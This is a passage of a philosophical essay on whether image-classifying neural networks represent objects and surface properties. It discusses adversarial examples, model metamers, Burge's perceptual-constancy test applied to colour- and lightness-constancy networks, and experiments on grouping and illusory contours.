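Unlike elephant skin, the features that a network's output depends on are sometimes invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes a picture of a panda that researchers changed too slightly for people to notice. A network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

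Slight changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture 224 pixels square consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a score is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If each number changes by 0.004 in whichever direction raises the score, the score goes up by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. A real network is more complicated, but it contains many sums of this kind.

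Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples often exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had thought that these examples exploit accidental quirks of the training photographs. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number. With two labels, written +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value multiplied by the correct label is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after someone has made the most damaging permitted change to each picture. If the average is 0.3 and the permitted changes can lower it by 0.5, the feature is useful but not robust, because the changes can make it point, on average, to the wrong label.

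To test their claim, they chose a different label for each photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and altered the pixels slightly until a standard classifier output that label. They then gave the altered picture the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

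With new labels chosen at random, the network correctly classified 63.3% of the test photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and 87.9% of those from a reduced version of ImageNet. Ordinary training gave 95.3% and 96.6%. A second version of the experiment, which gave all pictures from one category the same wrong label, is more convincing. Every dog might become a "cat", for example. A network that learned what people can see in these pictures would label ordinary dogs "cat" and get nearly everything wrong. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so they must have learned from the invisible changes, and what they learned must also apply to ordinary photographs.

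Not every adversarial example works like this. Ilyas and colleagues mention some, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a network can't learn to classify ordinary photographs. But where their explanation is right, the change to the panda may have added a pattern that is correlated with gibbons in ordinary photographs. A state that responds to the pattern would be accurate if it represented the pattern and inaccurate if it represented a gibbon. The choice is the same as with E, except that people can't see the pattern.

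### Noise that produces the same activations

An adversarial example looks the same to people as the original picture but produces a different output. In the opposite case, two pictures look completely different to people but produce the same activations. *MAME*, a study that uses human feedback to explore such cases, defines metamers as physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. The small filter described at the start has many metamers because it ignores the middle column of the patch.

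In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for whole networks. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Since each stage receives its input only from earlier ones, the label and the activations at all later stages matched too. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than the activations of randomly paired pictures match each other.

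People then tried to sort the metamers into 16 categories. They did well on metamers made from the early stages of a network, but they got worse with each later stage and were close to guessing by the last ones. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Accuracy fell in this way for all ten standard networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger collections of pictures. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so training with labels doesn't explain the drop.

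Feather and colleagues also tested networks trained on the repainted pictures from 2018. People found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise, so texture bias was not the cause either. A network can therefore classify most conflict pictures by shape even though its late states also occur in response to images in which people see no shape. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to give altered pictures their original labels, made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the difficulty.

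A system can have metamers and still represent things. Human colour vision does, since physically different mixtures of light can look exactly the same. But the late metamers make the disjunction problem worse. If E represents whatever triggers it, its content must include countless patches of noise that have nothing in common except their effect on one network, which is hardly a content at all. A historical theory of function can exclude the noise, because the noise never occurred in training and so contributed nothing to the network's success. It can't exclude the cat picture as easily, because although the picture never occurred in training, its texture did.

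### Artefacts and real features

Buckner thinks that debates about adversarial examples have overlooked a third category besides signal and noise. An artefact is a pattern that is useful for prediction but results from the way a system processes its input. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is some evidence of where the light was coming from, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner used to get a visual migraine in one German forest, probably because of sunlight flickering through the trees. The jagged pattern he saw was an excellent sign that he was in that forest, though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

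We can't conclude that a pattern is an artefact just because people can't see it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. A network might similarly respond to something real that we miss. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on what people want from it. The director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, so for him they weren't artefacts.

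Buckner proposes several ways to make progress, including studying which features of a network's design produce which patterns and checking whether different methods find the same pattern. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of different designs learn similar invisible patterns, which explains why an adversarial example made for one network often works on another. This is some evidence that the patterns are real, but the designs may share whatever produces an artefact. The evidence is weaker for the late metamers. When other networks failed to recognise one network's metamers, people usually failed too, which suggests that much of what makes the metamers equivalent to photographs is peculiar to that network.

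He also suggests intervening on a pattern to see what else changes. Taking medicine for the migraine would remove the jagged lines and leave the forest unchanged. If an intervention changed a protein's structure in the way a network's features predicted, that would be good evidence that the features were real. This test is harder to apply to pictures, because changing the pixels has no effect on any animal.

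Elephant skin is a real feature of elephants, so the cat picture doesn't involve an artefact. But E might still represent either the skin or the animal. Even if the pattern added to the panda were an artefact, a state that responded to it could have the function of indicating gibbons, much as someone could use lens flares to find the sun. Buckner's distinction helps to decide which patterns scientists should rely on, but it doesn't determine what a state represents.

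He also describes a study by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw adversarial images and often correctly guessed which labels a computer had given them. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks may judge similarity much as people do but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person can say that the cat picture looks like elephant skin but shows a cat. ResNet-50 has a single list of labels, and its training never required it to distinguish the two.

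### Three ways to fix the content

One proposal is that training targets determine content. The target for photographs of elephants was the label "Indian elephant", so E represents elephants and is in error about the cat. This is plausible for the output. The two versions of ResNet-50 were trained with the same target labels, one on ordinary photographs and the other on repainted ones. It seems right that both were supposed to identify the same kinds of thing and that one was better at it when texture was misleading.

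But we can infer little about a classifier's internal states from its target. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish pictures that contained a closed outline from pictures in which the main outline had a gap. It classified 99.95% of new pictures of the same kind correctly, but its performance fell almost to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines. Another network that could use only patches 33 pixels square still reached nearly 90%, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line. The ResNet-50 did not seem to rely on the same clue, so we don't know what it used. If the target determined what its internal states represent, they would represent closed outlines, and every failure with thicker lines would be a misperception of closedness. But the states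 are at least as likely to have represented something else correctly.

A second proposal, Shea's, is that a state has the content that best explains the system's success. ResNet-50 succeeds with ordinary photographs of elephants partly because some of its states correlate with elephant-like texture. But this explains why the label is right only if we add that elephants have that texture, whereas E's correlation with elephants explains it directly. So the best explanation seems to give different contents to different states: earlier ones represent texture, and E represents an elephant. On this reading, the network registers the texture of the cat picture correctly and goes wrong at a later stage. The result for patches nine pixels square supports the texture part of this explanation, because it shows how well a network can classify images using texture alone. In the version trained on repainted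 pictures, texture can't explain the success, so the earlier states that matter must represent something more like shape.

This seems the best of the three proposals, but it depends on how we describe the success. If success means matching labels to pictures, a state that represents "picture of the kind that people label 'elephant'" explains ResNet-50's success just as well as one that represents elephants. Yet the first state would be about pictures and the people who label them rather than about animals.

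On the third proposal, what a state represents depends on how later layers use it. Later layers respond to E by raising the score for "Indian elephant", and training preserved this response because it usually led to the correct label when the photograph showed an elephant. On a theory like Millikan's, E would therefore represent an elephant, while on one like Neander's, which appeals to what a state responds to, it might represent the texture. Appealing to use is difficult here because a classifier does little with its states. A zookeeper may feed an elephant but hang a piece of elephant skin on a wall, and this difference helps to show which of the two she took what she saw to be. ResNet-50 gives both the same label. A network that had to name both the animal and the material of its surface would provide better evidence, since one state might then raise the score for "elephant skin" but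 not for "elephant".

None of the three proposals shows that a state represents anything beyond the picture. The network received every elephant in the training photographs as pixel values, so wherever a wrinkled surface explains a success, a statistical pattern in the pixels can explain it too. Wichmann and Geirhos mention a network that learned to separate gloss from other aspects of an image without labels, but its states matched the physical properties of surfaces only imperfectly. Perceptual constancy would be one reason to prefer the distal content, if a state stayed the same when the light changed and the surface didn't. The different pixels must come from the same property of the surface, because the late metamers also change the pixels without changing the state.

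## Networks trained to name surface colours: Burge's constancy test

A surface's reflectance is the share of the light falling on it that it reflects. Suppose a dark grey surface has a reflectance of 0.2 and a paler one has a reflectance of 0.4. The dark surface sends 20 units of light to the eye under a light of strength 100, and so does the paler one under a light of strength 50. A system can then tell the two surfaces apart only by using the rest of the scene to separate the surface's contribution from the light's. People can often do this, and the ability is a form of perceptual constancy. Psychologists call it lightness constancy for shades of grey and colour constancy for colours in general.

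The American philosopher Tyler Burge holds that perception begins with constancies. He set out this view in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) and returned to the subject in a second book in 2022. His view is also relevant to the dispute about elephant skin, since several groups have trained networks that seem to have constancies.

### Registration and perception

Burge contrasts perception with sensory registration, in which a state merely responds to what affects the body. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of shivering, whose function is to indicate that the core of the body has become too cold. An animal can shiver when its core is warm, but we can explain the shivering without calling it inaccurate. According to Endre Begby's review of Burge's 2010 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge allows that one can invent accuracy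 conditions for such states, as philosophers have for thermostats and plants, but thinks they explain nothing. In his essay *Perception*, Burge also separates perceptual representation from the kind that information theory explains, of which tree rings would be an example.

Countless arrangements of surfaces and lights could send the same light to the eye, and the visual system has to settle on one of them. It does this through processes that favour likely causes over unlikely ones. Burge calls the laws that describe these processes formation principles. In *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, Ganson, Bronner and Kerr discuss a well-known theory of lightness that contains such a rule, which counts the brightest surface in view as white. White is given a reflectance of 1, so if the brightest patch in a scene sends 100 units of light, a patch that sends 20 gets the value 0.2. If the brightest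 patch sends only 50, a patch that sends 20 gets 0.4. The rule therefore distinguishes the two grey surfaces, provided that each scene contains something white. If the palest surface in view is grey, the rule makes it look white.

Neither the perceiver nor her visual system has to know the rule. Burge says the visual system doesn't represent its formation principles, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. He criticises philosophers who thought that perceiving objects requires language or a concept of objectivity, because on that view most animals would perceive nothing. So a network can't fail his test just because it lacks concepts.

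A system that follows such a rule can be wrong about a surface while every part of it works normally. To explain why the grey surface looks white, a psychologist has to mention the surface as well as the light at the eye. This is why Burge thinks explanations of perception require accuracy conditions.

It also separates him from Dretske and Millikan. Burge agrees that perceptual states have the function of indicating something, but he denies that being inaccurate is the same as failing to perform a function. An inaccurate predator detector that goes off too often might help an animal live longer, if the false alarms also made the animal stronger and more agile. This argument has less force against functions that come from training, because the usual loss depends only on the probability the network gave to the correct label. But engineers can also penalise a missed tumour more heavily than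 a false alarm, and a program trained that way could also succeed by being inaccurate.

### Naming colours under changing light

Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, trained networks to name the colour of a surface under many different lights. They made the pictures with a program that simulates how surfaces reflect each wavelength. Every picture shows an object floating in a simple room with six coloured patches on the back wall. The object has one of 2,115 shapes and one of 1,600 surface colours, taken from measurements of the Munsell chips, a standard set of colour samples ordered by hue, lightness and strength of colour. The light is one of 279 natural illuminations, including phases of daylight and light measured in forests. The researchers then reduced each picture to three numbers per pixel, using the measured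 sensitivities of the three kinds of cone cell in the human eye.

Each of the 1,600 chips had its own label, and the network had to pick the label of the chip that matched the object's surface. The main network, DeepCC, has only three convolutional layers, followed by two layers in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The researchers trained ten versions of it from different random starting points. They also trained ten versions of a control, Deep65, on pictures all lit by the same standard daylight.

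The study measured colour differences on a scale where equal distances look about equally different to people. The smallest difference people can notice is 2.3, and neighbouring chips are typically 7.3 apart. A change of light often shifted a surface's colour by more than 7.3, so a network that ignored the light would often have named the wrong chip.

The main test used 330 of the chips and four new lights, each 10 units from neutral. Two were a yellow and a blue that occur in natural daylight, and the other two were a red and a green from outside the range used in training. The researchers scored each answer with a constancy index:

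```
constancy index = 1 − (error ÷ shift)
```

The error is the distance between the correct chip and the chip the network named, and the shift is how far the light moved the surface's colour. Suppose the shift is 10. If the network names a chip 2.5 away from the correct one, the index is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it doesn't correct for the light and names the chip that would look this way in neutral daylight, the error is about 10 and the index about 0. An error of 14 gives −0.4, which means that something besides the change of light contributed to the error.

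DeepCC typically named the right chip in four pictures out of five, and most of its wrong answers were close neighbours of the right one. Its median constancy index was 1, and it scored above 0.83 for three quarters of the pictures. Experiments with people, which used other scenes, have seldom found higher values. The network's average index was highest under the yellow light, at 0.86, and lowest under the red, at 0.64. People also seem to compensate better for changes between yellow and blue, the direction in which daylight varies most. The network had this bias after training on natural lights, which suggests that experience of daylight could produce it in people.

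The control network named the right chip 86% of the time under the light it was trained under, but it was hardly ever right under the four new lights. So learning to name colours doesn't by itself produce constancy. Training on ordinary photographs may not do much to produce it either. Flachot and colleagues presume that the cameras used for ImageNet's photographs had already corrected the colours for the tint of the light, in which case part of the correction was made before any classifier received the images.

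A classifier might also label a tomato correctly in any light because it ignores colour and uses shape. This would not be colour constancy, since its state would stay the same if someone painted the tomato blue. A state with colour constancy stays the same when only the light changes, but it has to change when the surface colour does.

### Removing evidence about the light

To find out how DeepCC allowed for the light, the researchers altered the test pictures without training it again. They removed the six patches from the wall, or gave the patches the colours they would have in neutral daylight, or moved the object, still in coloured light, into a room in neutral daylight. They did the same with other networks, including a ResNet-50, the design that called the cat an elephant. The median index for each was:

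| Pictures | DeepCC | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| No patches | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Patches in neutral light | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| Whole room in neutral light | −0.46 | −0.32 |

DeepCC used the patches, especially the coloured ones. Hiding the red patch lowered its accuracy by an average of 9.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the white patch. The effect of hiding the red patch varied across the ten versions of the network, with one losing 22 points and another 2.3. ResNet-50 hardly needed the patches, but both networks failed when the whole room gave misleading cues about the lighting.

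In that last condition, DeepCC's typical error was 11.4, almost the same as the control network's 11.3. It named the chip that the object would have matched in neutral light, or one close to it. People would presumably fail too, because the picture contains no sign that the light on the object differs from the light in the room. The network was working properly, but in conditions where the method it had used successfully in training gives the wrong answer. Burge describes misperception in people in just this way. The error is also easier to describe than the one about the cat. If the light was yellow, for example, the network's answer would have been right for a yellower surface in neutral light.

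The object whose colour DeepCC named existed only as numbers in a rendering program, so there was no real surface to perceive. Burge holds that an accurate perception must be caused partly by the thing perceived. By this standard, none of DeepCC's correct answers expressed an accurate perception. The measurements of real chips connect the network with real surfaces only indirectly. But this is an objection to the experiment more than to the network, because researchers could connect a network of the same kind to a calibrated camera in a room full of painted objects.

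### Where constancy arises, and how the colours are arranged

The researchers also trained a simple probe on each of DeepCC's five layers to name the chip from that layer's activations. The constancy index rose steadily from the first layer to the last. When they removed the wall patches, the index rose as before through the first two layers and then more slowly.

Burge regards the difference between registration and perception as a "cut in nature", not a matter of degree, but this gradual rise has no obvious place for a cut. He could reply that constancy is a capacity of the whole visual system, so no single layer has to have it. But the same problem arises when we compare whole systems, since training could presumably produce networks with an index of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the difference is one of kind, it must lie in how we explain what a system does, which the index doesn't measure.

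The researchers also examined which colours produced similar activations in the network. For each layer, they averaged the activations that each chip produced and correlated these averages for every pair of chips. They then placed the chips as points in a space, with similar activations close together, and compared this arrangement with the Munsell system's, which reflects how similar the colours look to people. The Munsell arrangement accounted for 63% of the variation in the first layer and 91% in the fourth. In the fourth layer, the three main dimensions corresponded to yellow against blue, red against green, and light against dark.

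The training did not require this result. The loss treated every wrong chip as equally wrong, so it gave the network no information that orange is more like red than like green. An untrained network of the same design matched the Munsell arrangement less and less in later layers. But ResNet-50 and the other designs, which named colours better than DeepCC, never exceeded 53%. A network can therefore have excellent colour constancy without arranging colours as people do. Someone who thinks that seeing red involves its looking more like orange than like green would want evidence of such an arrangement as well as constancy.

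### People and a network on the same pictures

In *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave people and a network the same test of lightness constancy. The network takes a greyscale image and produces two others, one showing the reflectance at each point and one showing the light falling there. It was trained on rendered scenes containing blocks, balls and other simple shapes, with the correct values supplied for every pixel.

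In the test, one grey patch lay on a cube in the shadow of a large sphere, and another lay on a cube under a lamp. People turned a mouse wheel to change the reflectance of the second patch until the two seemed to match. Suppose that the shaded patch has a reflectance of 0.4 under a light of 50, and the other is under a light of 100. Someone with perfect constancy will set the second patch to 0.4. Someone who just equates the light from the two patches will set it to 0.2, since both patches then send 20. The researchers scored the settings in between like this:

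```
score = (log setting − log 0.2) ÷ (log 0.4 − log 0.2)
```

A setting of 0.28 scores about 0.5. For the network, the researchers looked for the setting at which it estimated the same reflectance for both patches.

The network scored 0.79 on average. The seven people in the analysis averaged 0.32 (the paper also gives 0.38), perhaps because the scenes were artificial and appeared on a flat screen. The effects of altering the pictures are more telling. The researchers changed the cube around the second patch so that its top sent as much light as the top of the shaded cube, which made the contrast between patch and cube misleading. People's average fell to 0.09, but the network's score didn't drop significantly. Removing the shadows from the floor made the network much worse but hardly affected people, several of whom said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any missing shadows.

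Burge's criterion concerns whether a system has a constancy, not how it achieves one, so the difference doesn't count against the network, but it does raise a question about people. Suppose a patch with reflectance 0.2 lies on a cube with reflectance 0.4. Under a light of 100 they reflect 20 and 40, and under a light of 50 they reflect 10 and 20, so the ratio is 0.5 both times. A state that registered only this ratio would remain constant when the light changed, without any estimate of the surface or the light. A sceptic could say that such a state still registers a feature of the light reaching the eye, only a more complicated one, and that constancy doesn't mark the beginning of anything new.

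In the altered pictures, however, patches with quite different reflectances looked alike, even though people's visual systems presumably registered the contrast correctly. If their visual states had represented only contrast, there would have been no illusion. The sceptic has to say that people drew the wrong conclusion from the contrast, but they were matching how the patches looked.

We can see where an error in the network comes from. When the shadows were missing, it estimated about the same light on both cubes and a much higher reflectance for the patch under the lamp. Its error about the light caused an opposite error about the surface. Explaining this in terms of accuracy is at least as natural as it is for human vision.

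A follow-up experiment showed that a network can achieve constancy in a way that would be useless outside its training pictures. Many rendering programs trace simulated rays of light, which leaves more speckle in the shaded parts of a picture. Flachot and colleagues trained the same design on such pictures, and it scored 0.97. It still scored slightly above zero when speckle was the only remaining evidence about the light, while the speckle didn't help people at all. "Speckled regions are in shadow" is true in the rendered world, although Buckner would call the speckle an artefact. Burge's formation principles also work only because they suit the perceiver's usual surroundings, but no animal has ever lived in the surroundings that the network's principle suits.

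### Constancy without labels

All these networks learned from correct answers that people supplied, whereas children must acquire constancy in some other way. Ernst, López and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy*, suggest that children learn it partly because the light on a thing changes while they are looking at it, as when a cloud passes or someone opens a curtain. To test whether this could work in principle, they rendered 50 cubes that differed only in colour. Each cube was surrounded by eight spotlights whose colour and brightness changed abruptly from one picture to the next, with about half off at any moment.

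Training rewarded the network for giving similar activations to successive pictures, which showed the same cube, and dissimilar activations to the other pictures in the batch. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. If a picture has a similarity of 0.9 to its successor and of 0.1 and −0.2 to two others, the formula that turns label scores into shares gives the successor a share of 0.56, for a loss of 0.58. The loss falls as the successor becomes more similar or the others become less similar.

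The researchers then fixed the network's weights and trained a simple probe with labels. The probe identified the cubes better from the network's final activations than from the raw pixels. Using those activations, it also did better than a network of the same design trained with labels from the start. In plots of the final activations, the cubes formed a rough circle in order of hue. Information about the spotlights decreased from layer to layer but never disappeared, which makes sense because a network needs information about the light to allow for it. Ernst and colleagues also used a ray-tracing program, but they removed the noise, which would in any case reveal a light's strength better than its colour.

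The result is only a proof of concept. The cubes had the same shape and position in every picture, and the lighting changed far more drastically than it would in a nursery. But unlike a network that fills in missing pixels, this one succeeded by finding what stayed the same in successive pictures as the light changed, which was the colour of the cube. A historical theory like Shea's therefore gives more reason to think that this network's states represent surface colour, even though the network was trained without colour labels.

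### Answers about colour, size and shape

Constancy tests also exist for vision-language models, which take pictures and text and reply in text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested 155 of them on ConstancyBench. Its 236 tests, mostly photographs and videos, cover colour, size and shape. For example, a test may show a white wall under coloured light, two similar cars at different distances, or a round plate photographed at an angle, so that its image is an ellipse.

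The average accuracy was 0.72 for shape, 0.59 for colour and 0.58 for size. Larger models did better on all three, and model scale made the most difference to accuracy on size. The weakest models scored below 0.2 and the strongest above 0.9. The two strong models that the paper names, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so these averages are a poor guide to what current models can do. Sun and colleagues suggest that shape was easiest because models can judge it using simple geometric shortcuts, while judging size requires some representation of depth.

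These scores are weaker evidence about constancy than DeepCC's. Flachot and colleagues varied the light and the surface separately and measured how far each answer lay from the correct colour. A model that calls a wall white might be allowing for the light, or it might have learned from text that walls are usually white. Some of the tests also come from classic psychology experiments, whose answers appear in textbooks. Sun and colleagues themselves ask whether the models have constancy or only reproduce correlations in their training data. Answering this would require measuring the models' internal activations while changing the light, distance or angle, as others have done with smaller networks.

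### Cameras that correct for the light

If constancy is enough for perception, some very simple devices perceive. Flachot and colleagues compared DeepCC with a rule called Gray World, which is based on the assumption that the colours in a scene average out to grey. The rule treats the average pixel as the colour of the light and divides every pixel by it. Suppose the surfaces in a room have an average reflectance of 0.5. Under a light of 100, the average pixel is 50, and a patch that sends 20 gets 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. Under a light of 50, the average pixel is 25, and a patch that sends 20 gets 0.8. Both values are twice the true reflectance, but their ratio is correct, so one average and one division are enough to tell the two grey surfaces apart.

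On the unaltered test pictures, this rule had a median index of 0.48. Cameras can correct their own colours in much the same way. The rule favours a likely cause and usually helps, but it gets surface colours wrong in a room where nearly everything is red. It is about as simple as the rule that the brightest surface is white, which psychologists use to explain human vision and engineers build into software. So Burge can't exclude the camera on the ground that its rule is too simple to need an explanation in terms of accuracy.

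Burge could say that the camera only imitates constancy, as he does about salmon. A salmon returns from the ocean to the stream where it hatched partly by smell, although currents constantly change the mixture of chemicals that reaches it. Burge concedes that this resembles constancy of direction, but he thinks that true constancy requires genuine representation, which the salmon's sense of smell lacks. This threatens to make his criterion circular, because constancy was supposed to show which states are genuine representations. He does offer an independent sign of representation, the ability to determine something's direction and distance without sampling one place after another. Begby replies that this standard comes from vision, and that a fish which picks out one stable smell from a changing mixture and follows it home already meets Burge's general description of perception. An ordinary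 camera would fail Burge's location standard, but a two-lens device that calculated distances might pass.

Adams and Maher report that Burge also requires a perceptual state to have a biologically evolved function of indicating something. This would exclude the camera, DeepCC and every other network, however good their constancy. But it is an odd requirement for Burge to rely on here, because he firmly separates accuracy from biological success. If an illusion can be explained without reference to survival, it is unclear why a system that has the same illusion for the same reason should fail to perceive just because it didn't evolve. Burge also requires that perceptions be states of a whole individual and not just of a subsystem, which is a separate reason to doubt that cameras perceive.

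### Distance, and errors that nobody corrects

Ganson and colleagues argue that perception doesn't require constancy either. People see how far away things are partly because their two eyes receive slightly different images, and the size of the difference depends on distance. Flat images don't determine distance, so the visual system has a problem of the kind Burge describes. But the mechanism that solves it is not a constancy mechanism, and could in principle work in an animal without any constancy mechanisms.

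Burge anticipates this in his book by counting stable perception of distance as a constancy too. A red circle, a blue square and a rough black body affect the eyes differently, but all three can look equally far away. Ganson and colleagues object that psychologists don't use the term so broadly. A grey surface also keeps its apparent lightness when its outline changes, but that isn't lightness constancy. Lightness constancy is interesting because the amount of light reaching the eye depends on both reflectance and illumination, which the visual system has to separate.

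Whether classifiers have constancies depends largely on whether the word is used broadly or narrowly. Unit 379 of InceptionV1 responds to curves at its own orientation almost regardless of their colour. In the broad sense this looks like a constancy, and most classifiers must contain thousands of similar units. In the narrow sense it isn't one, because the colour of a line was never mixed up with its orientation. The broad use therefore makes perception very common in machines, but the narrow use implies that people don't perceive distance by comparing the images in their two eyes. Burge could drop the word "constancy" and require only that the system solve a problem in which the stimulus does not determine its cause. Ganson and colleagues reject this as well, because they see no deep connection between solving such problems and being accurate or inaccurate.

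Adams and Maher raise a similar doubt. Burge thinks constancy distinguishes reality from appearance, because it separates the table's shape from the shape of its image on the retina. Adams and Maher object that the retinal image is as real as the table, and that it isn't an appearance, since it doesn't represent anything. Indicating something further away doesn't make a state more capable of being accurate. They also ask whether seeing a sphere would fail to be representation, since a sphere casts the same outline from every side. Burge can answer this question more easily than the general doubt, because he requires only a capacity for constancy, and someone who sees a sphere uses a system that can also deal with cubes. The sphere's image also shrinks with distance, so seeing its size still requires constancy.

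They add that human constancy is usually incomplete, so what people see is a compromise between the surface and the light that reaches the eye. The scores of about a third in the 2026 study are an example. If Burge's test requires a state to follow only the surface, people hardly ever perceive lightness. But if a score of about a third is enough to pass, the Gray World algorithm may pass too.

Adams and Maher propose that a system has representations in its own right only if it can change its behaviour when it is inaccurate. A person who ought to stop talking can do this, but a window that ought to be shut can't shut itself. On their view, constancy mechanisms are like the window, since the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even in people who know about it. Those people can correct themselves, however, and Adams and Maher allow that the mechanisms may have accuracy conditions as parts of a larger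 system. Burge might object that this again demands too much of simple animals, though many of them can change what they do after a mistake. A network's weights do change in response to errors during training, and in the experiment with the cubes this happened without anyone supplying the right answers. Once training ends, though, DeepCC will keep making the same mistakes until someone trains it again.

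## Occluded shapes and grouping: whether networks represent objects

DeepCC identified the colour of a surface, but each of its pictures contained only one object, so it never had to match colours to objects. Most scenes contain many objects. When you look at a shelf, you may see that one cup is white and the cup beside it is blue, and you could point to either. Many philosophers conclude that perception picks out particular things and represents them as having properties. On this view, the content of perception is closer to "that cup is white" than to "there is a cup, and there is something white".

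An image classifier's score for "cup" does not obviously refer to a particular object. If a photograph contains two cups, the score doesn't determine which one it is about. If there is only one, the score is arguably about that cup, because the cup caused it. Human perception may be about particular objects for the same reason. If an exact duplicate replaced your cup, you would be in the same internal state, but you would be seeing the duplicate. But when you see two cups, your internal state also groups each cup's features together and keeps them separate from the other's, which a list of scores doesn't do.

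Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with fruit. Suppose a layer has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four units, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. The layer registers every feature but not which color belongs to which fruit. Psychologists call the task of keeping each object's features together "binding". Early convolutional layers could avoid the problem because their activation maps preserve positions, but the label scores do not.

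A network may not even need the parts of a thing to be in the right places to label it. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues describe an experiment with black silhouettes of things such as camels. Networks were better at labelling silhouettes with misplaced parts than silhouettes with jagged outlines, while people were better with the jagged outlines.

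### Measuring how things look to a network

Because we cannot ask a classifier how pictures look to it, Jacob and colleagues (2021) restated known effects of human vision as comparisons of distances between a network's activations. They assumed that pictures that look very different should produce activations that are far apart.

In the Thatcher effect, a portrait looks grotesque if someone turns its eyes and mouth upside down, but people hardly notice the change when the whole portrait is upside down. A network shows the effect if its activations for the normal and altered portraits are further apart when both portraits are upright than when both are inverted. For example, suppose two units give (5, 1) and (2, 5) for the upright pair, and (3, 2) and (3, 4) for the inverted pair. The upright activations are 5 apart and the inverted ones are 2 apart, so this network would show the effect.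 Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, credit Jacob and colleagues with evidence that networks capture the Thatcher effect, sensitivity to things that don't belong in a scene, and Weber's law, on which the smallest difference people notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are comparing.

None of these three effects requires a network to pick out one object among several. Grouping is more relevant to whether networks represent objects. For over a century, Gestalt psychologists have studied how people see separate elements as belonging together, for example because the elements are close to each other or lie along a line. Biscione and Bowers tested 16 networks for grouping with a method that Pomerantz and colleagues had used on people.

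The method starts with two pictures that differ only in the position of a single dot. The experimenter adds a second dot at the same place in both. The new dot alone can't help anyone tell the pictures apart, but it may be close to the original dot in one picture and far from it in the other. People were 0.38 seconds faster at finding the odd one out among four pictures when they could use this difference in distance. They were 0.22 seconds faster when the line through the two dots slanted differently in each picture, and 0.36 seconds faster when three dots formed a straight line in one picture but not in the other.

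Biscione and Bowers compared the networks' activations. If the activations are 2 apart for the single-dot pictures and 3 apart for the two-dot pictures, the added dot has made the pictures easier to distinguish, as it does for people. Convolutional networks were sensitive to closeness, slant and straightness in a human-like way, but only in their output layer. With 17 sets of more complicated line figures, most networks showed grouping for only a few sets, again only at the last stage. Vision transformers and networks trained without labels resembled people less than convolutional networks did.

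The stage at which grouping happens matters because psychologists widely assume that grouping comes before recognition and makes it easier. If so, the visual system can separate a thing from its surroundings before identifying it, which would explain how you can see a particular thing without knowing what it is. Biscione and Bowers found no grouping in the early or middle layers of any network they tested. They leave open whether richer training, such as experience of an interactive three-dimensional world, would produce it or whether networks need a different design.

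### Edges that are not there

A Kanizsa square consists of four black discs, each with a wedge missing, arranged so that the wedges form the corners of a square. People see edges running between the discs, though the paper there is blank. Rotating the discs slightly makes these illusory edges bow outwards or inwards, so the shape looks fat or thin.

In *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) tested whether AlexNet also fills in the edges. They replaced its 1,000 labels with a single unit for "fat" or "thin" and trained only the weights leading to that unit. All 22,000 training pictures had real curves drawn between the discs, so the space between the discs was always informative. The network misclassified 2.7% of 2,128 new pictures.

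Accuracy alone couldn't show how the network decided, because the angle of the discs is enough to give the answer. So the team added random noise to each of 100,000 test pictures, at a contrast where the network was right about 75% of the time, and correlated the noise at every pixel with the activation behind the decision. If chance dark specks midway between two discs tended to push the answer toward "fat", that spot would show up as relevant. In test pictures with real curves, both the discs and the curves were relevant, but in another 100,000 trials without the curves, only the discs were. In an earlier experiment with people by Gold and colleagues, the blank space between the discs had been relevant too.

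The people saw each picture for at most half a second. With more time they might have relied on the discs as well, though Baker and colleagues think this unlikely. The experiment also examined only what influenced one decision, so an earlier layer could have registered the illusory edges even if the new unit didn't use them.

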